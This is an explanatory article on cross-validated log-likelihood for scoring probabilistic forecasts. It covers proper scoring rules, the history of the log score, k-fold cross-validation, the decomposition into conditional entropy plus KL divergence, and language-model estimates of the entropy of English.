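# Cross-validated log-likelihood as a measure of probabilistic forecasts

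## What does it mean to score a predicted distribution on held-out data?

Cross-validated log-likelihood measures how well a forecasting method predicts when each forecast is a whole probability distribution. To compute it, a statistician fits the method to part of the data, looks up the probability or probability density that the fitted method gave to each outcome in the rest, and averages the logarithms of those numbers. Cross-validation repeats the fitting with a different part held out each time, so that every outcome is held out once. Meteorologists, econometricians and machine-learning researchers use versions of the measure and call it by half a dozen names.

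### Point forecasts and predictive densities

A point forecast is a single number, such as 18 degrees for tomorrow's maximum temperature. It doesn't indicate how far the outcome might be from that number. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this limitation with a fair die. A forecaster who must name one face can only pick at random, but one who may state a distribution can give each face a probability of 1/6, which is all there is to know about the next roll.

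For a continuous quantity, such as temperature, the forecast is a predictive density q(y|x), where the inputs x are whatever the forecaster knew beforehand and y is a possible outcome. The actual outcomes come from the true conditional density p(y|x), which nobody knows except in invented examples.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, because it is a probability per unit of y. The chance that the outcome lands in a short interval of width d around y is roughly q(y|x) × d, and only the total area under the curve has to equal 1. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over an interval 0.1 wide therefore has a density of 10 throughout that interval. A normal (bell-shaped) density peaks at about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so any normal forecast with a standard deviation below about 0.4 rises above 1 near its centre. Changing the units of y from metres to centimetres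 divides every density by 100.

In an invented example, X and e are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and Y = X + e. Three forecasters have to predict Y. N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

- Forecaster A issues N(X, 1), which is the true conditional density.
- Forecaster B ignores X and issues N(0, 2), the overall distribution of Y.
- Forecaster C issues N(X, 0.25), with the right centre and half the right standard deviation.

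B's forecast is a climatological one, the usual baseline in meteorology. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day, for which a climatological forecast might be a smoothed version of the local record for past July 4ths.

### The log score and its relatives

The log score of a single forecast is ln q(y|x), the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome that occurred. Suppose that X = 1 and Y turns out to be 1.2. The densities at 1.2 are 0.391 for A, 0.197 for B and 0.737 for C, so the log scores are −0.94, −1.63 and −0.31. C does best here, but a single outcome settles very little. Over n outcomes,

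mean log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ|xᵢ),

and higher is better. Log loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, so lower is better, and its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Both conventions are in use. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that Gneiting and Raftery's influential paper treats higher scores as better while most of the more recent literature does the opposite. Because densities can exceed 1, a log loss can be negative, and there is nothing wrong with a forecaster whose log loss is.

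The log score uses a logarithm because probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that the log score is the only score that gives the same total whether one scores several independent events separately or together. Differences in log loss can also be read as ratios. If one set of forecasts has a log loss 3 bits lower than another's, it placed on average 2³ = 8 times as much density on the outcomes (*Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology*, 2020). This average is a geometric mean, so a few very bad forecasts can lower it a lot.

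A difference in log scores can also be read as a betting return. In MacKay's imaginary football match, Brazil beat Ghana. An entrant who had given Brazil a 55% chance scores ln 0.55 = −0.60, and one who had given them 50% scores −0.69. Suppose the second entrant is a bookmaker who offers fair odds at their own probabilities, and the first bets all their money across win, draw and loss in proportion to theirs. After Brazil's win, the first entrant has 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times the original amount, and ln 1.1 equals the difference between the two log scores. A third entrant was certain of a draw, so they gave the win zero probability and score minus infinity. Some statisticians consider this a defect of the score, but MacKay replies that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result does go bankrupt.

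Mean squared error, the most familiar measure for point forecasts, uses only the centre of the distribution:

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is the mean of the predictive density for case i.

Two quantities from information theory complete the vocabulary. The first is entropy, the average surprise in a distribution, with −ln p as the surprise at an outcome of probability p. In a worked case by Novik, in *From Entropy to Model Evaluation and LOO-CV*, an event of probability 0.9 carries 0.15 bits of surprise when it happens and its complement carries 3.32, which makes the entropy 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. For a continuous outcome an integral replaces the sum:

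h = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting q when outcomes follow p:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)] dy.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two densities agree. Novik works it out for a forecast with the right spread and a misplaced centre. When p is N(0, 1) and q is N(μ, 1), the divergence is μ²/2, so misplacing the centre by one standard deviation lowers the expected log-likelihood by half a nat per outcome.

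That property of KL makes the log score a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected log score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611. Overstating the chance as 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.765, and understating it as 0.5 lowers it to −0.693.

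Plausible-looking scores can lack this property. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance as a penalty. The sum looks like the textbook formula of squared bias plus variance, but it lacks the property. In the example above, A would have an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for issuing the true density, while C would have a lower expected penalty of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A forecast with the right centre and zero variance would have an even lower expected penalty of 1.

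### Where the log score came from

The statistician I. J. Good presented the log score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society at Cambridge on 22 September 1951 and published it in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). The paper's summary describes a method "for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" and mentions a connection with information theory. Good had in mind a fee for forecasters. According to *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2013), a forecaster who gives an event probability p receives ln(bp) if it happens and ln(b(1 − p)) if it does not. The constant b is chosen so that no one can profit in the long run by always quoting the average frequency, which requires ln b to equal the entropy of the average frequencies (Williamson and colleagues print b itself as the entropy, which looks like a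 slip). Where it rains on half of all days, b is 2. A forecaster who always says 0.5 earns ln 1 = 0, while one who says 0.8 earns 0.47 on a wet day and loses 0.92 on a dry one.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, ahead of Good, with being the first to think about honest forecasting. In 1950, Brier introduced a quadratic score for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, although Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good's paper.

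In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that, with more than two possible outcomes, Good's logarithmic rule is the only proper score that depends smoothly on the probability assigned to the actual outcome and on nothing else. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* removes the smoothness condition and also offers an informal argument for the rule. A weather forecaster who gives rain a chance of 1/4 and then sees rain gains 2 bits of information, because the probability of rain has quadrupled to 1. The log score, taken to base 2, measures how many bits the forecaster still had to learn from the event.

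The rule has since gained other names. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) lists "ignorance", from a 2002 paper by Roulston and Smith, and "predictive deviance", from work published the year before. In machine learning the usual terms are log loss and cross-entropy.

### Why the outcomes must be new

Most statistical models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the highest mean log-likelihood, or log score, on the data at hand, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. A score computed on those same data therefore overstates how well the model predicts new data, because the parameters have been fitted to the sample's noise as well as its regularities.

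Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and a forecaster estimates the mean by the average of n observations. Forecasting with the true distribution gives an expected log loss of 1.419 nats. The fitted forecast has an expected log loss of 1.419 − 1/(2n) on the observations used to fit it and 1.419 + 1/(2n) on new ones. With 20 observations, its loss is on average 0.025 nats lower than the true distribution's on the data used for fitting and 0.025 nats higher on new data.

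The error grows with the flexibility of the model. At the extreme, a method could store every training outcome and predict a normal density centred on it with standard deviation 0.001. Its log score on each training case would be +5.99, and narrowing the density further would raise the score without limit. On a new case where the outcome misses the centre by just 0.01, the log score would be −44.

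Lindgren's simulation falls between the two. Lindgren generated 20 points from a model in which both the mean and the logarithm of the variance change linearly with the input, fitted the four coefficients, and compared the fitted model with the true one. The comparison used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which for a normal forecast is twice the log loss minus a constant, so lower is better. On the 20 fitted points, the fitted model scored 0.943 and the true model 1.002. On 2,000 new points, the fitted model scored 1.510 and the true model 1.082. The fitted model's log loss was therefore 0.03 nats lower than the true model's on the original points but 0.21 nats higher on the new ones. Not all of that 0.21 is overfitting in the narrow sense, because the new inputs ranged from −0.5 to 1.5 and the original ones only from 0 to 1, so about half of the new forecasts were extrapolations.

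### The k-fold procedure

A single held-out test set is enough when data are plentiful, but with less data it wastes observations, and the score depends on which ones happen to be in the test set. K-fold cross-validation uses every observation for both fitting and testing, though never for both in the same round. For n independent pairs (x, y), the steps are as follows.

1. Shuffle the pairs and split them into k parts of nearly equal size. Common choices of k are 5 and 10.
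2. Set the first part aside and fit the model to the other k − 1 parts.
3. For each pair in the part set aside, give the fitted model the input x, obtain the predictive density, and record ln q(y|x) at the outcome y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other parts set aside in turn, fitting the model afresh every time.
5. Average the n recorded logarithms.

In symbols, if q₋ⱼ is the predictive density from the model fitted without part j,

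cross-validated mean log-likelihood = (1/n) Σⱼ Σ₍ᵢ in part j₎ ln q₋ⱼ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

With 100 pairs and k = 5, the analyst fits the model five times, to 80 pairs each time, and obtains 100 logarithms, each from a model fitted without the outcome being scored. Everything the analyst estimates from data belongs in step 2, including the spread of the predictive density and any choice of input variables made by looking at the outcomes. If the analyst estimates the spread once from all 100 pairs, the held-out outcomes influence the predictions they are used to score. Competing methods should also be scored on the same outcomes, because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, averages over different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the cases.

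Setting k equal to n gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* combines with the log score. The practice of judging models by their likelihood on fresh data predates its popularity in machine learning. Gressmann and colleagues find important parts of it in a paper by Geisser and Eddy that compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian predictions on common terms, and they report that cross-validated log loss is a common measure in modern work on estimating conditional densities. The procedure is convenient for this kind of comparison because it requires only the density at each outcome, regardless of how the method arrived at it.

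### Three forecasters, two rankings

Forecasters A, B and C have no parameters to fit, so for them the choice of folds is irrelevant, and their average scores on a large sample settle down to expected values that one can calculate by hand. For a normal forecast N(m, v), the log loss at outcome y is

−ln q(y|x) = ½ ln(2πv) + (y − m)²/(2v).

To get the expected log loss, replace (y − m)² by its expected value, which is the expected mean squared error. For A and C the error y − m is e, with an expected square of 1. For B it is Y itself, with an expected square of 2. Hence:

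- A: ½ ln(2π) + 1/2 = 0.919 + 0.500 = 1.419
- B: ½ ln(4π) + 2/4 = 1.266 + 0.500 = 1.766
- C: ½ ln(π/2) + 1/0.5 = 0.226 + 2.000 = 2.226

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(X, 1) | 1 | 1.419 |
| B | N(0, 2) | 2 | 1.766 |
| C | N(X, 0.25) | 1 | 2.226 |

A's log loss is also the entropy of the noise e. C ties with A for first place on mean squared error but comes last on log loss, behind even B, which ignores X. In geometric mean, A places 1.41 times as much density on the outcomes as B does, and 2.24 times as much as C does.

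## Why does the held-out log-likelihood estimate conditional entropy?

A forecaster who sees only X cannot expect a log loss below A's 1.419 nats. That figure is the conditional entropy h(Y|X), the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. The expected log losses of B and C exceed it by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and each forecast.

### Entropy plus divergence

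Let q be a predictive density that someone has settled on before a new pair (X, Y) arrives. Adding and subtracting ln p(Y|X) gives

−ln q(Y|X) = −ln p(Y|X) + ln [p(Y|X)/q(Y|X)].

Now take the expected value of both sides over new pairs:

E[−ln q(Y|X)] = E[−ln p(Y|X)] + E[ln (p(Y|X)/q(Y|X))].

The first term on the right is h(Y|X) by definition. For the second, fix the input at x and average over the outcomes that can follow it. The result is ∫ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] dy, the divergence between the two densities at that input. Averaging over the inputs as well gives the identity

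E[−ln q(Y|X)] = h(Y|X) + E[KL(p‖q)].

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call the first part the irreducible loss and the second the reducible loss. Held-out data can estimate the left-hand side because the mean log loss over independent outcomes converges to it by the law of large numbers, as Commenges (2015) notes in *Information Theory and Statistics*.

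Since the divergence is never negative, the expected log loss is at least h(Y|X), with equality only when q = p (apart from inputs that have probability zero). The mean log-likelihood therefore estimates −h(Y|X) minus the average divergence, although it is often described as an estimate of −h(Y|X) itself. The two terms can't be separated using the score alone. A log loss of 1.5 nats could come from a perfect forecast of a noisy outcome or from a poor forecast of a more predictable one.

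The derivation also assumes that the outcome Y had no influence on q. Otherwise the second term is not an average divergence, and the log loss can fall below h(Y|X) by any amount, as happens with a method that stores its training outcomes. If the pairs are independent, k-fold cross-validation satisfies this assumption for each part j, because given the other k − 1 parts, q₋ⱼ is a fixed density and part j consists of new pairs. The cross-validated log loss therefore estimates h(Y|X) plus the average divergence of k models, each fitted to a fraction (k − 1)/k of the data.

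According to Commenges, that divergence is about r/(2n) in expectation for a maximum-likelihood fit to n observations, if the model family has r parameters and contains the true density. A linear regression with an intercept, a slope and a noise variance has three parameters. With 100 pairs and k = 5, each fit uses 80 pairs, so the excess over the entropy is about 3/160, or 0.019 nats. If the family doesn't contain the true density, some divergence remains however much data the analyst collects. In the running example, a normal density with a constant mean and variance converges to B's forecast N(0, 2) as the data grow, and B's excess is 0.347 nats.

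The bound applies to the expected log loss, so the mean over a finite sample can fall below it by chance. A's log loss on a single outcome is 0.919 + e²/2, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the mean over 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.07. In about one in six samples of that size, A's mean log loss is below 1.35 nats, although the entropy is 1.419.

Other strictly proper scores also have the best expected value only when the forecast is the true conditional density. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem that a score is strictly proper exactly when, for every pair of random variables X and Y, the expected score is best if and only if the forecast equals the true conditional distribution of Y at almost every x. Strict propriety implies this condition because the expected score is an average over x, and at each x only the true conditional distribution gives the best expected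 score. The converse holds because, when X is constant, the condition reduces to the ordinary definition of strict propriety.

Every proper score also has its own entropy, the expected loss of the true distribution, and its own divergence, the extra expected loss of any other forecast. In the earlier rain example, the true chance is 0.7 and the stated chance is 0.9. Under Brier's quadratic score, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the divergence is 0.2² = 0.04. Under log loss, they are 0.611 and 0.154 nats. Unlike other proper scores, the log score has Shannon's entropy as its lowest expected loss, which information theory uses to measure uncertainty and the lengths of codes.

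### What the gain over the climatological forecast measures

B issues the true overall density of Y, also called the marginal density p(y). For B the divergence term is the average of KL(p(y|x)‖p(y)) over x, and this average is the mutual information I(X;Y), the amount by which knowing X lowers the entropy of Y:

I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X) = 1.766 − 1.419 = 0.347 nats.

For normal variables, as Commenges notes, the mutual information is the logarithm of the factor by which the inputs reduce the standard deviation of Y. Knowing X reduces it from √2 to 1, so I(X;Y) = ln √2 = ½ ln 2, or half a bit. Information from successive inputs adds up. If a second input, independent of X, accounted for half the variance of the noise e, observing it too would reduce the remaining variance from 1 to 0.5 and add another ½ ln 2.

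The same quantity converts into the familiar share of variance explained. For normal variables that share is 1 − exp(−2I), which comes to one half here. (Commenges prints the exponent as −I, which does not reproduce the ratio of variances and looks like a slip.)

The figure of 0.347 is an average, and B's divergence from the true density varies widely with the input. When X = 0, the true density is N(0, 1) and the divergence is only 0.097 nats. When X = 2, the true density is N(2, 1) and the divergence is 1.097 nats. Learning the input can even raise the uncertainty about Y. In an example from Commenges, an aircraft engine catches fire on one flight in a thousand, half of those flights crash, and no others do. Before anyone checks the engines, the entropy of a crash is about 0.006 bits. For a passenger who sees flames it rises to 1 bit, yet the average over all flights falls to 0.001 bits.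 A high log loss on a subset of hard cases may therefore be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than to bad forecasts.

An analyst who doesn't know p(y|x) can still compute how much a forecast gains over the marginal density:

gain = E[ln q(Y|X)] − E[ln p(Y)] = I(X;Y) − E[KL(p‖q)].

The expected gain never exceeds the mutual information between the inputs and the outcome. If a model gains 0.2 nats on a large held-out sample, the inputs carry at least about 0.2 nats of information about the outcome, whatever the model assumes. A gain of zero or less is much weaker evidence that the inputs carry no information. C's gain is 1.766 − 2.226 = −0.460 nats, although C uses an input that carries 0.347 nats.

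This lower bound depends on having the true marginal density. With an estimate m(y) in its place, the expected gain becomes

I(X;Y) − E[KL(p‖q)] + KL(p(y)‖m(y)),

and the last term inflates it. If the analyst took N(0, 4) for the marginal density, A would appear to gain 0.443 nats, which is 0.097 more than X can supply. Fang and Lee (2024), in *Predictability Analysis of Regression Problems via Conditional Entropy Estimations*, describe this difference between two log losses as an existing estimator of mutual information, the "difference of entropies". Each log loss overestimates its own entropy, so the difference can err in either direction.

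The inflation is small when the baseline is good. For a normal marginal with two parameters fitted to 80 observations, it is about 0.013 nats by the r/(2n) rule, provided that the outcomes are normal. If the outcomes are skewed or lumpy, the inflation from a normal baseline could be far larger, and a flexible density estimate, fitted within the same folds as the model, is a fairer comparison.

### Units and the zero of the scale

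The entropy of a continuous outcome depends on its units. Multiplying Y by c divides every density by |c|, which adds ln|c| to every log loss and to the entropy. Converting metres to centimetres therefore adds ln 100 = 4.605 nats, while converting metres to kilometres subtracts ln 1000 = 6.908 nats, which would turn A's log loss of 1.419 into −5.489.

Commenges shows that the entropy of several common distributions is the logarithm of the standard deviation σ plus a constant, which is 1.419 for a normal distribution, 1.242 for a uniform one and 1 for an exponential one. A normal distribution therefore has negative entropy whenever σ is below 0.242. Zero entropy has no special meaning for a continuous outcome, and comparing the log loss of a temperature forecast with that of a rainfall forecast makes no sense.

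Rounding gives h a more concrete interpretation. If an observer records Y to a precision of d, each recorded value has a probability of about d times the density at that value, so the entropy of the recorded value is about h − ln d. For A's outcomes recorded to the nearest 0.1, that is 1.419 + 2.303 = 3.72 nats. This entropy cannot be negative because the recorded value is discrete.

Entropy also does not depend on how far apart the likely values are. Commenges compares two forecasts of a storm's wind speed in km/h. One is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The other gives equal weight to two normal distributions centered at 50 and 200, each with standard deviation 3. The second forecast leaves open whether the wind will be ordinary or devastating, but its entropy is lower, at about 3.2 nats compared with 3.7 for the first. Anyone who needs to know whether the wind will exceed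 150 should score that event directly. The event's entropy is close to zero under the first forecast and 0.69 nats under the second.

Changing units adds ln|c| to both forecasters' log losses, so the difference between them stays the same. A leads B by 0.347 nats in metres and in kilometres. A nonlinear transformation changes the log loss by an amount that depends on the outcome. For example, suppose one analyst models income, y, and another models ln y. The density of y is the density of ln y divided by y, so the second analyst must add the average of ln y to the log loss before comparing it with the first analyst's.

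Transforming the outcomes can give the climatological forecast a log score of zero. Let F(y) be the overall probability of an outcome at or below y, and replace each outcome Y by U = F(Y). If Y is continuous, U is uniform on [0, 1], so the climatological forecast has density 1 everywhere and a log score of ln 1 = 0. For any other forecast, the change of variable divides the density q(y|x) by the overall density p(y), so the log score becomes ln [q(y|x)/p(y)].

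The mean log-likelihood on this scale is the gain over the marginal density, which is 0.347 for A, 0 for B and −0.460 for C. The best attainable value is I(X;Y), and the conditional entropy of U is −I(X;Y). When the analyst estimates F from data, the estimated marginal density scores zero, and the gain can be inflated as before.

Exponentiating puts the scores back on the scale of probabilities. Nelson (2016), in *Reduced perplexity*, recommends this step because exp(−log loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities or densities that a forecaster gave to the outcomes. Exponentiating also turns the sum of entropy and divergence into a product. C's geometric mean density is 0.108, which is 0.242 × 0.446. The first factor is the geometric mean for the true density, and the second is the fraction of it that C achieves with the wrong spread. Nelson observes that for a normal distribution,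 the first factor is the density one standard deviation from the centre.

Similarly, exp(gain) is the geometric mean of q(y|x)/p(y). For C, this mean is 0.63, so C places on average 37% less density on the outcomes than a forecaster who ignores X. A gain of 0.01 nats means 1% more density per outcome.

### Can anything bound the entropy from below?

Held-out log loss gives an upper bound on the conditional entropy but no lower bound. With a lower bound as well, an analyst would know how much a better model could still reduce the loss. Fang and Lee derive one from h(Y|X) = h(Y) − I(X;Y), where an upper bound on the mutual information gives a lower bound on the conditional entropy.

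Fang and Lee take their upper bound from Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) in 2020. CLUB is the mean log score on real pairs minus the mean log score on shuffled pairs, in which each outcome is paired with another case's input. The more the outcomes depend on the inputs, the more shuffling lowers the score. They subtract CLUB from the log loss of a fitted marginal density and call the resulting estimator LMC.

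In the running example, with A's density as q, the log loss is 1.419 nats on real pairs and 2.419 on shuffled ones, because a shuffled pair has an expected squared error of 3 instead of 1. CLUB is therefore 1.000 nats, above the true mutual information of 0.347. LMC's estimate from below is 1.766 − 1.000 = 0.766 nats, which is 0.653 nats below the true conditional entropy of 1.419, even though both densities are exactly right. With B's density as q, shuffling doesn't change the log loss, so CLUB is zero and LMC is 1.766 nats, which is above the true conditional entropy.

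Fang and Lee derive the condition that separates the two cases. LMC stays below the conditional entropy only if the divergence of q from the marginal density, averaged over inputs, exceeds the sum of the divergence of q from p(y|x) and the divergence of the fitted marginal from p(y). They argue that flexible neural networks can make the last two divergences as small as desired. They still prefer the name "under estimator" because the data can't confirm that a particular fit meets the condition, which involves E[KL(p‖q)], the unknown difference between expected log loss and conditional entropy. The margin for error is also smallest when X carries little information about Y, because the average divergence between p(y) and p(y|x) is then close to zero.

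McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on stronger guarantees in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. It applies to any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, lies below the entropy with high probability. This number rarely exceeds ln(2kN²), where k is a constant that determines how often the number may exceed this ceiling. With k = 10, the ceiling is 16.8 nats for a thousand samples and 30.6 for a million. The proof replaces the distribution with another that has at most 2kN² possible values, so its entropy cannot exceed the ceiling. N samples are too few to tell the two distributions apart reliably.

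The paper's 2020 published version gives the same kind of limit for mutual information, where a guaranteed lower bound can grow only with the logarithm of N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) adapts the argument to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and finds that n samples from each distribution can certify at most ln n nats. Certifying 10 nats would take at least 22,000 samples from each, and 20 nats at least 485 million.

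These ceilings hardly affect a regression in which the inputs provide less than one nat of information about the outcome, since ln 100 is 4.6 nats. They matter more for images or long passages of text, where mutual information can be large. According to Fang and Lee, McAllester and Stratos responded to the limit by proposing the difference of entropies, an estimate of mutual information that is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

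Estimating conditional entropy faces a simpler obstacle, which applies however little information is involved. If X is continuous, no input occurs twice, so the analyst sees only one outcome for each x. A finite sample therefore cannot rule out that Y is an exact but very complicated function of X, in which case the conditional entropy would be minus infinity.

A lower bound on the expected log loss therefore requires outside knowledge, such as an assumption that the true density changes smoothly with x or a measurement of the noise. If a thermometer's error is known to be independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, no forecast of its readings can have an expected log loss below 1.419 + ln 0.2 = −0.190 nats.

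### The entropy of text

In research on written English, the upper bound on conditional entropy has fallen over many years as models have improved. The outcome is the next character or token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), and the input is the text before it. Characters and tokens are discrete, so the log-likelihood uses probabilities instead of densities, and the entropy cannot be negative.

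In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as about 1 bit per character. An alphabet of 27 equally likely symbols would need 4.8 bits, so roughly 80% of printed English is redundant. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM replaced the human guessers with a statistical model based on sequences of three words, and obtained an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character. This figure is higher because a three-word model predicts English less well than a human reader, so its log loss is further above the entropy.

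Modern language models have lowered the bound. A model's log loss on a text, in bits, is also the length to which it can compress that text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 2.58 bits per byte for the compression program gzip on Wikipedia text and 0.85 for a language model trained on fairly modest hardware. (A byte is about one character of English.) On a different collection of texts, models with hundreds of billions of parameters reach 0.54 to 0.55.

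Models divide text into tokens differently, so log loss per token depends on the length of the tokens. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter model on 925 stories from Reddit. That is 3.7 bits per token or, at three to four characters per token, roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's estimate.

The bound is valid only if it counts all the information the forecaster received about the outcome. Badger and Neligeorge trained a model that receives a compressed summary of the whole passage, including the tokens it has yet to predict. On full-length passages, its log loss was 2.297 nats per token, against 2.549 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The summary takes up another half a bit (0.347 nats) per token, which brings the total to 2.644. The ordinary model therefore gave the tighter bound.

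The entropy falls when the forecaster sees more of the preceding text. Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the log loss of four language models as the context grew. On general web text, the loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters but was still falling at about 10,000. Poems had a higher log loss, which appeared to level off. A figure for the entropy of English is therefore incomplete without the kind of text and the length of the context.

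Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's log loss with the entropy of its own predictions. The two agreed closely at long contexts for three of the models. They would agree if the models had found the true distribution, but the researchers caution that there are other possible explanations. For example, the entropy of B's forecast is 1.766 nats, exactly its expected log loss, even though B ignores an informative input. C's forecast has an entropy of only 0.726 nats, which is below the true conditional entropy. The entropy of a model's forecast therefore can't supply the missing lower bound.

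Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models by scoring them on the same 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training.

| Model | Log loss (nats per byte) | Log loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters (mean of six training runs) | 0.915 | 1.320 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.395 | 0.570 |
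| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.366 | 0.527 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.353 | 0.509 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.340 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.334 | 0.481 |

They describe these figures as measured cross-entropies, not estimates of conditional entropy. To estimate the floor, they assumed that log loss approaches it along power-law curves as models grow, and fitted curves to five families of models with the same floor for all five. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.352.

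They cut the range off at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already achieved that value, so the entropy could not be higher. Apart from sampling error, this upper limit follows from the identity alone. The lower limit depends on the power laws continuing beyond the models tested. Both limits apply to predictions from at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the results of Scheibner and colleagues suggest that the floor would be lower with more context.

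## How accurate is the k-fold estimate, and when are random folds wrong?

Analysts interpret a cross-validated log loss as an estimate of one of three quantities. The conditional entropy h(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any forecaster can attain from the inputs. The fitted model's loss is the expected log loss of the model that the analyst fits to all n observations and then uses. The method's average loss is the mean of the fitted model's loss over all possible samples of n observations.

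### Which loss the average estimates

In k-fold cross-validation each fit uses only m = n(k − 1)/k observations. For independent data, the expected value of the score is exactly the method's average loss at that smaller sample size, a result of Arlot and Celisse that *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates. By the r/(2m) rule for a correct model with r parameters, the excess over the entropy with ten parameters and 200 observations is:

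| Procedure | Observations per fit | Excess over the entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 folds | 100 | 0.050 |
| 5 folds | 160 | 0.031 |
| 10 folds | 180 | 0.028 |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.025 |
| Fit to all the data | 200 | 0.025 |

Five-fold cross-validation therefore overstates the method's average loss at n = 200 by 0.006 nats, and ten-fold by 0.003. In general, the bias is r/(2n(k − 1)).

The rule requires a model with few parameters relative to the amount of data; otherwise, the bias can be much larger. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a regression with 500 candidate inputs, of which four mattered. With 50 observations, the fitted models' squared error averaged 2.37, while the ten-fold cross-validation estimate averaged 2.61. With 100 observations, the figures were 1.54 and 1.61. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross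 validation with stable learners*, construct realistic cases, including regularised fitting and stochastic gradient descent, in which the error of the k-fold estimate doesn't vanish as the data grow. They recommend a bias-corrected version.

For ordinary least squares with independent normal noise of constant variance, Bates and colleagues proved that, given the inputs, the cross-validated squared error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The proof uses the fact that least-squares residuals are independent of the estimated coefficients. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, and the true error only on the coefficients. Cross-validating a second data set, with new outcomes measured at the same inputs, would therefore be just as informative about the original model as cross-validating the data used to fit it.

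The theorem also holds for the log loss of a normal forecast with a known spread, because that loss is squared error divided by a constant, plus another constant. When the analyst also estimates the spread, the independence is no longer exact, because the estimated spread affects both the score and the true loss. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the two. Cross-validation is therefore better understood as an estimate of the method's average loss.

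The distinction matters little in practice for small models. The ten-parameter model's excess over the entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats across samples, and the noise in the cross-validated score is several times larger.

### Noise and paired differences

For a correct normal forecast such as A's, the log loss of one outcome has a variance of ½, so the mean over n outcomes has a standard error of √(0.5/n). That is 0.050 nats for 200 outcomes and 0.022 for 1,000. With 200 outcomes, the standard error is eight times the bias of five-fold cross-validation. The log loss varies even more when a forecast is overconfident. Forecaster C understates the variance of the noise by a factor of four, so the log loss has 16 times the variance and its mean over 1,000 outcomes has a standard error of 0.089 nats.

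Much of this noise is common to all the forecasters, because an outcome that surprises one usually surprises the others too. A comparison of two models should therefore begin with the difference at each outcome,

dᵢ = ln qₐ(yᵢ|xᵢ) − ln q_b(yᵢ|xᵢ),

and take the standard error of the mean difference as the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n.

Suppose a fourth forecaster issues N(0.9X, 1), which is nearly right. Its expected log loss is 0.005 nats higher than A's. The difference between their log losses has a standard deviation of 0.10 when both are scored on the same outcomes (pairing) and 1.00 when they are scored on unrelated outcomes. An analyst needs about 1,600 outcomes with pairing, or about 160,000 without it, for the true difference to equal two standard errors. Pairing helps less when the forecasts differ more. For A and B, it reduces the standard deviation only from 1.00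 to 0.71.

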